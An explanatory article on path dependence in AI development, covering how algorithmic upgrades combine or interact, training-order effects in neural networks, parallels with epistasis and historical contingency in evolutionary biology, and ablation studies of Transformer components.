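# Path dependence in AI development: when improvements to a system stop behaving like independent upgrades

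## Independent upgrades and path-dependent development: what the difference is

In artificial intelligence (AI) development, path dependence means that what a system can do, or how it responds to the next change, depends on its history of changes in ways that a summary of its current state, such as a list of its parts or a test score, does not capture. Independent upgrades, by contrast, each improve the system by a fixed factor regardless of what else engineers have changed, so multiplying the factors gives the total improvement. The AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger use "path dependence" more narrowly to mean the sensitivity of a trained model's behavior to the details of its training. The broader sense covers changes to a whole system across many versions.

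Forecasters like the stack because it lets them predict by multiplying a few numbers. Whether real systems behave that way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between parts of a system.

### What an AI system consists of

A modern AI system is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so the network gradually learns patterns in the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a process with several stages. Separating five levels makes it easier to count upgrades.

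The architecture is the design of the network. Most leading systems use the Transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism that picks out which parts of the input bear on each other. An architecture upgrade can replace the whole design, as when the field moved to the Transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one piece at a time. It can also replace a small part, such as the method for encoding each word's position.

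Data is the text, code and images the network learns from, and an upgrade could be a better filter for low-quality web pages. Pretraining is the long, expensive first training run, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers improve it with a better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) or a better split of computing power between a larger network and more data.

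Post-training is further training of the network that pretraining produced, for instance on examples of people following instructions or on problems with checkable answers. It can cost far less than pretraining. The scaffold, also called the harness, is everything around the model that turns it into an agent able to act over many steps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists system prompts, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries and the code that coordinates them. A new search tool is a scaffold upgrade, and so is a rule about when the agent should stop and check its work. Because the scaffold is ordinary text and code, both people and the agent itself can inspect and edit it.

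### Compute-equivalent gain

The effects of these upgrades are measured in different units. A new optimizer lowers prediction error, while access to a calculator raises a mathematics score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) puts them on one scale using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation ("compute") to get the same improvement without the upgrade.

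To calculate the gain from an upgrade, researchers train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C and measure its performance. They then do the same with the upgrade added, which gives a higher performance. Next, they estimate the compute, C′, that the old method would need to reach that higher level. The gain is C′/C. If the old method would have needed five times the compute, the upgrade has a gain of 5×.

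One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tests is above 20×. An upgrade's gain can vary widely between tests. Training a model to follow human instructions had a gain above 3,900× on instruction-following and none on many other language benchmarks. A compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on the upgrade, the test and the reference algorithm (the older method in the comparison).

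A measured gain may also apply only at a particular scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f is constant, one number is enough, but if f changes with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a gain measured in a small experiment will misstate the gain in a large training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar distinction, comparing new and old algorithms first at a baseline amount of compute and then at larger amounts.

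Let P(C) be the performance of the old method with compute C. An upgrade worth 2× gives P(2C) on the same budget. If a second upgrade is worth 3× on a system that already has the first, it triples the effective compute, and the pair gives P(6C). Multiplying the gains to get 6× therefore assumes that the 3× measured on the old system also holds on the upgraded one.

Forecasts multiply larger factors in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5× in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5× in hardware investment and 3× in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25×, then rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute by another 3× for post-training enhancements to get 30×.

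Some of the multiplications in these forecasts are safer than others. Compute per dollar times dollars spent equals compute, by arithmetic. Multiplying by algorithmic efficiency as well requires that algorithms help equally at every scale, a condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) attaches to its own model of AI progress. Multiplying one algorithmic gain by another also requires that neither changes how much the other helps. Davidson and colleagues warned that gains from enhancements and from scaling "might interact and compound in nontrivial ways". They did not try to quantify the effect, and they left open how much the enhancements would help when combined.

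### Four ways for two upgrades to combine

Suppose upgrade A gives a 2× gain and upgrade B a 3× gain when each is added alone to the same starting system (the numbers are invented). These two measurements are compatible with at least four different situations.

| Case | A first, then B | B first, then A | What fixes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6× | 6× | The separate gains |
| Interacting but order-free | 4× | 4× | The final set of components |
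| Order-dependent | 5× | 3× | The sequence of changes |
| Discovery-dependent | 2×, because nobody finds B | 6× | Which upgrades the search reaches |

If upgrades A and B are independent, their separate gains determine their combined gain. A laboratory can test such upgrades one at a time, in any order, and multiply the gains.

Suppose instead that A and B together yield 4×, whichever comes first. They now interact, because their joint effect differs from the 6× that their separate effects predict. The joint gain may be smaller because both upgrades fix the same weakness, which only needs fixing once. It can also exceed 6× when one upgrade supplies something the other needs. Adam, a popular optimizer, is a real example of an upgrade whose value depends on context. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it makes Transformers more efficient to train, yet most of the best LSTMs relied on other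 optimizers. Their own experiments on small language models also found that joint gains differed from the product of the separate ones.

This is not yet path dependence, because A and B produce the same 4× system in either order. The order does change how much credit each upgrade receives, which is why people can mistake this for path dependence. If engineers install B first, they see a 3× improvement from B and then only 1.33× from A. If they install A first, they see 2× from each. Two teams that used different orders could therefore disagree about how good B is, even though the final set of components is enough to determine the result without knowing the history.

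In the order-dependent case, A followed by B gives 5×, but B followed by A gives 3×, so a system that got B first gains nothing from A afterwards. Both systems have the same parts list, so predicting their performance also requires knowing the order in which the upgrades were added. This order effect is path dependence relative to the parts list. Equal test scores can also hide path dependence. Two systems with different histories might both perform at 4× today, and a third upgrade might then double the performance of one and do nothing for the other.

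A forecaster needs far more information when upgrades interact, and more still when their order matters. For ten independent upgrades, ten measurements are enough. If the upgrades interact but their order doesn't matter, there are 1,024 possible combinations, each of which could have its own value. If order matters too, the full set of ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million sequences. Nobody would measure all of those, and most of the differences may be tiny in practice, but a forecaster would need evidence of that before relying on it.

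In the discovery-dependent case, A and B together may give a 6× gain regardless of which is adopted first. But a team that adopts A first never finds B, because adopting A changes what the team tests, what it has the resources to test, or what looks promising, so it stays at 2×. A team that finds B first still finds A later and reaches 6×.

Scale could plausibly cause path dependence. Davidson and colleagues note that many post-training enhancements only start to work once models are large enough, and that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more. Researchers who tried this prompting on a small model could reasonably have seen little benefit and dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A team with a small budget would have good reason to discard such algorithms.

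The remedies also differ. A team that missed B may need only a published paper describing it. Information alone does not help a team that applied A and B in the worse order, because it has to return to an earlier version of the system and redo the work, or find a later change that undoes the damage.

### Retraining from scratch and modifying in place

The same two upgrades can fall under different cases depending on how developers install them. Suppose a team adopts dataset A in March and dataset B in June, then in July trains a new network from random weights on a fixed mixture of both. If the team had adopted B first, the training recipe would have been the same, and so would the model, apart from the randomness in any training run. The datasets may well interact, since they may contain much of the same material, but the order of adoption does not affect the model.

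Now suppose that the team keeps one network throughout, trains it further on A in March, and trains the result on B in June. Each round of training starts from wherever the previous round left the weights. The June round may overwrite part of what the network learned in March, or build on it in a way that the reverse order would not allow. Here 5× one way and 3× the other is at least possible. (A run from scratch has an internal order as well, with pretraining before post-training. That order is part of the recipe, and anyone who has the recipe can repeat it.)

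Changes to scaffolds can also be independent or path-dependent. Swapping one search tool for another usually has no lasting effect. But a memory store that fills up over months of use depends on what came before, and so does code that an agent has written on top of its own earlier code.

Retraining from scratch does not remove all the effects of a system's history. Developers increasingly train new models on material that older models produced. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed include fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations and having models write their own practice problems. An earlier model can influence a successor through such data even if the two share no weights. Developers also found the training recipe through a search, and retraining does not add the upgrades that the search missed.

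Laboratories mix the two methods, occasionally pretraining a new model from scratch and modifying it many times before the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Because post-training modifies existing weights, a larger share of progress now happens where order effects could arise, though they may not be large.

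### When AI systems take part in their own improvement

The difference is more than a technical question about accounting because people increasingly share the job of choosing upgrades with AI systems. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic reported the figure itself and added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the measured work.

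Self-improvement here means that an AI system produces changes to itself, its scaffold or its successor. This links upgrades in a way that ordinary engineering does not, because the system that looks for upgrade B has already been changed by upgrade A. Outside engineers who install A still have the same ideas about what to try next. If A made the system better at writing code but no better at judging experiments, its next proposals may lean toward problems that code can solve. This is the discovery-dependent case, with the system itself doing the searching, and it could arise even if the effects of all the upgrades, once found, simply multiplied together.

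The routine character of most AI research also suggests path dependence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress as incremental: scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it, and trying again. Each fix addresses a fault in the current version, and a version with a different history would have had different faults. But different lines of development may eventually run into the same faults, and if the same fixes work for all of them, the early differences will matter little.

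Direct evidence on which tendency is stronger is scarce, partly because researchers have rarely recorded the data needed to compare them. Chen and colleagues classified 1,250 papers on self-improvement by what each system improves and how far humans remain involved. They acknowledge a gap in this scheme: if one system first improved its answers, later the evaluator that grades them, and finally the way it does research, it would appear as three unrelated entries. They considered adding a system's trajectory as another dimension but decided against it because they knew of no measurement in those papers that could capture it.

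We have to use the existing evidence to answer three questions: whether upgrades interact, whether their order matters, and whether the resulting differences persist. Testing whether two upgrades interact requires four systems: one with neither upgrade, one with each alone, and one with both. Testing whether order matters requires applying the same upgrades in both orders, with equal amounts of training and enough repeated runs to tell an order effect from chance. Testing whether differences persist requires giving both systems the same further upgrades. Suppose one system is at 5× and its twin, with the order reversed, is at 3×. If both then reach 12×, the early difference caused some delay and little else, at least on that test. If they reach 20× and 12×, the original ratio has persisted through all the later upgrades.

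## Theory: how order can matter and how path dependence can be measured

### Interaction and credit

Taking logarithms turns multiplied gains into added ones, which makes any departure from independence easy to see. Let f(A) be the compute-equivalent gain of upgrade A alone, f(B) the gain of upgrade B alone, and f(A,B) the gain of the two together, all measured against the same starting system. Their interaction is

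log f(A,B) − log f(A) − log f(B).

The result is zero if the gains multiply, negative if the combined gain is less than their product, and positive if it is greater. For example, the invented upgrades worth 2× and 3× separately yield 4× together. In base 2, where one unit is a doubling, the logarithms of these gains are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1.585 = −0.585. This corresponds to a factor of about 0.67, so the pair delivers two thirds of the 6× expected if the upgrades were independent.

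Biologists have studied the same quantity for decades as epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. *Epistasis and the Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance* describes experiments in which beneficial mutations helped less in combination than their separate effects predicted. A population can therefore acquire beneficial mutations at a steady rate while its fitness rises more and more slowly. A forecaster who saw the same flattening curve in AI might conclude that researchers were running out of ideas, even if the new ideas were as good as the old ones and their benefits overlapped.

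The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose two upgrades each add 10 points to a test score of 50 and together add 20. They do not interact on the scale of points, but they interact slightly on a logarithmic scale, because each upgrade alone multiplies the score by 1.2 and the two together multiply it by 1.4 rather than 1.44. Anyone who reports an interaction therefore has to name the scale. The logarithm of compute-equivalent gain is a sensible choice because forecasters multiply those gains.

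When upgrades interact, there is no single right way to divide the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives each upgrade its average contribution over all possible orders. In the example, A contributes 1 if it comes first and 2 − 1.585 = 0.415 if it comes second, for an average of about 0.71. B contributes 1.585 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of about 1.29. The averages add up to the joint gain of 2, but they don't show how much each contribution depends on order. Two upgrades worth 1.63× and 2.45× in any order would have the same Shapley values. An engineer deciding whether to add A to a system that already has B needs A's contribution when it comes second, 0.415, rather than its average.

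Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this method to divide progress on ImageNet, an image recognition test, among better algorithms, more compute and more data. They note that each factor's share depends on the order in which new values replace old ones, so they averaged over all six orders. Algorithms received 64.9% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, both neural networks. For the improvement from AlexNet to the later BiT-L, algorithms received 40.8% and compute 47.2%. The six orders are orders of calculation within a fitted model, and no one tested them by developing the systems in each order. The method also assumes that each set of upgrades has a single value. If a pair's value depends on the order of the upgrades, an analyst would have to average its two values first, which removes the order effect.

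### When a change helps one system and harms another

Interactions matter most when they reverse the sign of an effect. In sign epistasis, a mutation is beneficial alongside some mutations and harmful or useless alongside others. A reversal from helpful to harmful remains under any rescaling that preserves the ranking of results, whereas the size of an interaction can change.

The classic demonstration is *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006). The team studied five mutations in a gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin-like antibiotics. Together the five mutations raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime by a factor of about 100,000. The team built all 32 combinations and measured their resistance, which let them check all 120 orders in which the mutations could accumulate.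 They assumed that a mutation spreads only if it immediately raises resistance. Under that rule, 102 of the 120 orders are impassable because each contains at least one step that does not raise resistance. Of the remaining 18, between two and four account for half of the total probability, depending on how strongly selection favors bigger gains.

For example, one of the mutations, M182T, has no measurable benefit in the original enzyme but raises resistance about 23-fold in an enzyme that already has the mutation G238S. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable, and M182T corrects this instability, which the original enzyme does not have. *Experimental and In Silico Analysis of TEM β-Lactamase Adaptive Evolution*, a study of 206 combinations of mutations in the same enzyme, found that the mutations conferring the new function were especially common in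 pairs with sign epistasis.

An AI team that keeps a change only when it improves the current benchmark score follows the same rule as natural selection. For example, a component that selects the best of several candidate answers doesn't help while the model's candidates are all wrong, so the team would reject it and might not test it again once the model improves.

Although some routes in the β-lactamase study were blocked, every open route would eventually lead to the same enzyme, because every combination short of the best one had at least one improving mutation available. A population can get stuck only if every available single change makes things worse even though some combination would make them better. If A alone cut performance to 0.8×, B alone cut it to 0.9×, and both together gave 4×, a searcher who accepted only immediate gains would stay at 1×.

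Even this kind of trap may have a way out through changes the analysis left out. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examined 29 small landscapes, each with four mutations and 24 direct orders, and found that between 1 and 12 of the orders were open. Routes that did not head straight for the destination made adaptation easier. Engineers also have an advantage over bacteria because they can test two changes together or accept a temporary loss on purpose. Sign epistasis is therefore a reason to look for lock-in in AI development, but does not establish it.

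Path dependence may also be possible without epistasis. According to *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, evolution without epistasis has no meaningful contingency, because later mutations would not depend on earlier ones. That inference assumes that new variants turn up at the same rate whatever came before, which is not true when earlier discoveries change the rate of later ones.

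### Rerunning history from saved states

A single history cannot show whether an outcome was inevitable, likely or a fluke. The best model for testing this is the long-term evolution experiment that Richard Lenski began with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. The populations have evolved separately for more than 50,000 generations in the same medium, where glucose is the main food. Lenski's team freezes samples along the way. Frozen bacteria can resume growing, so the team can return to a saved state and run evolution again.

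History made little difference to fitness, the usual summary measure. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few percent. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on citrate, which had been in every population's medium from the start.

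To test whether that population was simply lucky or its earlier evolution had prepared it, Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted it from different points in its past. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations, according to results reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008). Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, so they inferred that an enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. A likely mechanism, described in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, is that the population had adapted to feeding on acetate, which changed its metabolism so that access to citrate went from harmful to slightly beneficial. This is another example of sign epistasis, which here helped determine whether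 a population found a major innovation at all.

Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute this reading in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, questioning what the absence of citrate users from the other flasks shows about contingency. The replays measure how readily each saved strain evolves citrate use under the conditions of this experiment. They don't show that only this history could have led to it, because other histories might also do so in an environment that rewarded citrate use more strongly.

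Replays can also refute a historical explanation. After the citrate users took over, bacteria that could not use citrate survived beside them for more than 10,000 generations and then disappeared. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, expected to find that the citrate users had evolved into unbeatable competitors. They ran 20 replays from a sample frozen less than 500 generations before the extinction and 20 from an earlier sample. The supposedly doomed bacteria survived in all 40. The researchers concluded that a rare accident in the laboratory had probably killed them off. (Twenty survivals out of 20 still leave room for a recurrence rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.)

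"Contingency" can therefore mean either that the same state can lead to different outcomes, as in the extinction, or that the outcome depends on the preceding state, as in the citrate replays. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* distinguishes these two meanings. Only the second is path dependence, and separating it from chance takes many replays from each of several saved states.

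### Why two training steps do not commute

In a neural network, order can matter on the scale of single training steps. Let θ be the weights and L_A(θ) the loss, or the network's error, on dataset A. The gradient g_A points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights by −η g_A, where η is the step size. The Hessian H_A is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

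Suppose the network starts at θ₀ and takes one step on A and then one on B. The first step changes the weights by −η g_A. This also changes B's gradient, from g_B to approximately g_B − η H_B g_A. After the second step the weights are

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A.

The opposite order gives the same expression, except that the last term is η² H_A g_B. Subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

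with an error of order η³. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for smooth losses. The expression in parentheses is the commutator of the two updates, which mathematicians call a Lie bracket. It is zero when the step on each dataset changes the other's gradient in the same way, and in that case the order has no effect at this level of approximation.

A network with a single weight is enough to check the formula. Its losses on the two datasets are L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½(θ + 1)², so A pulls the weight toward 1 and B pulls it toward −1. The weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The step on A moves the weight to 0.1, where B's gradient is 1.1 instead of 1, so the step on B moves it to 0.1 − 0.11 = −0.01. The opposite order ends at +0.01. The gap is −0.02, which matches the formula's 0.01 × (−1 − 1). The dataset used last has slightly more influence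 because the first step moves the weight away from that dataset's minimum, which makes its gradient larger.

The gap of 0.02 comes from just one step on each dataset, and it grows with more steps. After ten steps on A and then ten on B, the weight ends at about −0.42, while in the opposite order it ends at about +0.42. Developers usually train on datasets in long blocks, so a small one-step gap is weak evidence that order won't matter in practice.

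The formula is accurate in real networks over short distances. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested it on seven language models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters, and the measured order effect matched the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.002. The step size at which swapping two updates changed their combined result by 10% varied by more than three orders of magnitude across models and pairs of tasks, and by up to 15-fold between pairs within one model. In 15 of 41 cases, order already mattered at distances where the effect of each update on its own was still easy to predict, so a team could forecast single changes accurately and still be wrong about sequences of them.

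Predicting order effects on new data is much harder. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculated the commutator from one sample of data, trained on a second and measured the results on a third. When they calculated and trained on the same sample, the predicted and actual directions agreed almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.9987 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). With separate samples, the median similarity was 0.043. Sweeney made an easier prediction about which of two orders would give the lower loss on a target task. For instruction tuning, predictions based on the commutator were correct 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset and 73.1% after 20. In a set of trials on a Llama language model, accuracy had fallen to 65.3% after 50 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

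The commutator keeps some of its predictive value over a whole training run. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained image classifiers on pairs of tasks in both orders. The amount a network forgot of task A almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two orders. Kwapong acknowledges that this is nearly true by construction, because a task trained last ends near its own best result, so the difference is mostly damage from training on B after A. The more informative test used the commutator, measured during the first 20 steps on B, to predict the order effect several hundred steps later. The rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.83 where the networks had learned their tasks well, but 0.03 and 0.29 where a network had reached only 78% accuracy.

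Most developers also use optimizers with memory. Momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so an early gradient keeps acting for more steps than a late one. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that with such optimizers the order effect is generally proportional to η instead of η², which makes it far larger at small step sizes. Memory can also reverse the direction of the effect. In the one-weight example, with momentum that keeps 90% of the old average at each step, A followed by B ends at about +0.009, closer to the minimum of the dataset that came first. Part of that advantage is temporary, because most of the effect of B's gradient has not yet reached the weight when it is measured.

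Over a long run, the total effect of order depends heavily on whether the order is random. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) compares the order effects of successive steps to waves that can cancel or reinforce each other. Under random shuffling, they add up like a random walk, so 10,000 effects of one unit each produce a total of about 100 units. If they all point the same way, the total is 10,000 units.

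### When the differences fade and when they grow

Whether an order effect lasts depends on later training. Suppose the two versions of the one-weight network, at −0.01 and +0.01, both continue training on the average of the two losses. Each step now multiplies the weight by 0.9, so the gap between the two versions shrinks by a tenth. After 50 steps the gap is about 0.0001, and both weights are approaching zero.

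The same happens with any number of weights if the shared objective is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), has a single lowest point, and the steps are small enough. Training then leads to that point from any start. LeDoux writes that order is irrelevant to the final solution under convexity, but convexity alone is not enough. If the bowl has a flat floor, the two systems can stop at different points on it, where they would score equally well on the shared objective but might still respond differently to the next task. The gap also doesn't close if the developers keep alternating between A and B at a fixed step size. In the example, repeating A then B settles at about −0.053 after each pair, and repeating B then A settles at about +0.053, so the gap grows from 0.02 to about 0.105.

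Neural networks have non-convex losses, so training can turn a small difference between two networks into a large one. If the shared objective is instead ¼(θ² − 1)², it has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge between them at zero. The same training then moves the network at −0.01 to −1 and the one at +0.01 to 1, so a gap of 0.02 becomes a gap of 2. If the networks had started at 0.5 and 0.52, both would have ended at 1. An early difference is decisive only near a ridge, and only if the two valleys differ in a way people care about.

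### Five ways to measure path dependence

"Order matters" can mean several things, and no single experiment tests them all. The table defines five measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction size | log f(A,B) − log f(A) − log f(B) | Systems with neither upgrade, each one alone, and both |
| Swap-order effect | log f(A then B) − log f(B then A) | Both orders, with equal training and repeated runs |
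| Path share of variance | Variance between the averages of different histories, divided by total variance | Several histories and several replays of each |
| Persistence | Difference after identical later training, divided by the difference before it | Two systems with different histories and the same later training |
| Predictive value of history | Reduction in prediction error from adding history to the current score | Many systems with recorded histories and later results |

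Interaction size takes the fewest resources to measure, but it is sensitive to noise because it combines four measurements. If each has an independent error of 0.3 on the base-2 scale, the error of the interaction is 0.6. The −0.585 in the earlier example would then be indistinguishable from zero.

If one order gives 5× and the other gives 3×, the swap-order effect is log₂(5/3), or about 0.74. The comparison should use the systems' behavior rather than their weights, since different weights can compute the same function. It should also cover more than one task, because A followed by B will often favor B. Most importantly, it needs enough runs. In Sweeney's study of shuffling, of two data mixtures compared at the highest learning rate, the one that was better on average did worse in about 44% of the pairings of one run from each. By Sweeney's formula, reliably detecting a gap that small would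 take roughly 175 runs per mixture, and the study had 25.

The path share of variance is calculated from the replay experiments. Suppose three histories lead to average scores of 60, 64 and 68, and replays of the same history vary with a standard deviation of 2. The variance between histories is 10.7 and the variance from chance is 4, so the path accounts for about 73% of the total. That figure applies only to these three histories, and three nearly identical ones would give a much smaller share. Too few replays inflate the estimate, because chance alone makes the averages differ.

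Persistence is 0 if the early difference disappears, 1 if it stays the same, and above 1 if it grows. In the valley example it is 100. A persistence of 0 needs checking on a harder test, because two systems can look equal when both have reached the maximum score.

The last measure is closest to what forecasters want to know. It tests whether, when two systems have the same score today, knowing how they got there helps predict what they will do next. Clade metaproductivity, which rates a coding agent by how well its descendants perform, is an attempt to capture potential that the agent's current score doesn't show. But even in a system with no path dependence, older scores can improve a prediction by helping to average out noise in today's score. Researchers therefore have to measure the current score precisely, ideally on several tests, before attributing the better prediction to path dependence.

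Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026), in *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, ran an experiment that meets most of these requirements on a very small scale. They trained two kinds of small network to reconstruct two signals, using different training histories that favored the same signal. One kind always received a clearer version of that signal, and the other received a larger penalty for getting it wrong. Across 40 random seeds, the two kinds matched on five measures of accuracy within tolerances set in advance.

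Then both received the same ten training updates, which favored the other signal. The network that had always seen its signal clearly cut its error on the newly favored signal from 0.81 to 0.57, while its error on the original signal rose from 0.40 to 0.59. The other network's errors changed much less, from 0.82 to 0.70 on the newly favored signal and from 0.40 to 0.48 on the original. Knowing a network's history therefore clearly helped predict its response, even when its current accuracy was known. But the difference did not persist, and by update 500 the two networks had reached a similar balance between the signals. The size of the measured difference thus depended on when the networks were tested, and a single test at update 500 might have missed it.

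### Path dependence is relative to a description

Most of the difference between these networks came from their optimizer state, which carried over from earlier training and was not reflected in the accuracy scores. Takahashi and colleagues trained the networks with Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and uses it to set how far that weight moves. When they swapped these averages between the networks and left the weights alone, the network that had changed less became the one that changed more. When they reset Adam's stored state in both networks, about 95% of the difference in the ten-update response disappeared.

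Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, define training as having memory if knowing its history changes the prediction of the next update, even when the current weights and batch of data are known. They add that this dependence disappears if the description of the current state also includes the optimizer's averages, the state of the data shuffler and any other stored information. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Its next update depends only on the current state if that state includes the running averages and the step count. Otherwise, the update depends on history.

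For a whole AI project, the complete state would include the weights, the optimizer state, the code, the archive of earlier versions and whatever the developers have learned. Given that state, the past has no further influence, or as philosophers say, the state "screens off" the past. Path dependence is therefore always relative to a description that leaves out part of the complete state.

A critic could reply that this makes the concept empty, because every system is path-dependent under a crude enough description and none is under a complete one. The term would then describe only our ignorance of the system. This objection holds against anyone who chooses the description after seeing the results. For example, if the description omits which dataset a team used, the team's history will predict the outcome because it includes that choice.

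It fails once the description is fixed in advance, because the claim can then turn out to be false. A parts list predicts how some upgrades will perform, but it fails for those whose effects depend on order. This difference is a fact about the upgrades, and a forecaster can infer from it that the list needs another entry. Takahashi and colleagues could also identify which entry was missing.

A complete description would also be of limited use to a forecaster. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to a new round of training without running that training. A short record of what the developers did, and in what order, may be far more useful, even though the weights in principle contain everything relevant.

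History can matter even when a description of the current state is complete. In the urn models that economists use for technology adoption, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, so a few early accidents can settle which technology dominates. Once the current number of users of each technology is known, the order in which they arrived doesn't help predict what happens next, but the early accidents shaped those numbers. Likewise, the one-weight network's position near the ridge is enough to predict its future, and the order of two training steps determined that position. If history improves predictions made from a summary of the current state, the summary omits something that matters. Testing for persistence shows whether early differences last, which can happen even when the summary omits nothing.

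Measuring path dependence also requires specifying which outcome to compare. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a case in which history affected the viruses' genes but not their observable traits. Lenski's populations had nearly the same fitness but differed strikingly in what they could eat. Two AI systems with different histories could likewise score the same on a benchmark but behave differently outside it.

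The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint that stores only the weights discards two thirds of the numbers that determine the next update. Replaying training from such a checkpoint starts from a different state than the original run, and the first steps may differ for that reason alone.

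## Ablation experiments: do algorithmic improvements multiply?

An ablation experiment removes or reverts a component of a system to see what it contributed. Comparing the effects of removing components separately and together tests whether their gains multiply, and Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to know which algorithms were responsible.

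### Reverting components one at a time and together

The team first trained a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on web text. They then replaced one component at a time with an older version, tried at least three learning rates (step sizes) for each variant, and measured how much compute the variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every variant could reach. A model at that loss is still very poor and typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 200.

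| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of each word's position | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Placement of normalization, which keeps signals in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
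| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |

If these gains multiply, a Transformer with all the newer versions should be 3.55× as efficient as one with all the older versions. Gundlach and colleagues built the older model, which they call the Retro Transformer, by reverting all four components together (they count the two normalization changes as one). The modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro Transformer. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted improvement of 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×.

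The four components together produced 23% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale, where independent gains add. The whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer produced 67%.

These two shortfalls largely reflect the same measurement. The 21.7× prediction appears to multiply the 3.55× prediction by the measured gap of about 6× between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer. Both predictions are therefore too high by the same factor of about 2.7. The second share looks better only because the 6× step is included in both the prediction and the result.

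The factor of 2.7 also depends on how the team read their data. They took the 1.33× and 7.9× from smooth curves fitted to models of many sizes, but they report in a footnote that individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9× instead. With those figures, the four components deliver 78% of the predicted log gain. The gap between the LSTM and the Retro Transformer shrinks to about 2.2×, which lowers the prediction for the whole step to about 7.8×. On a log scale, the measured 5.9× is 87% of that prediction.

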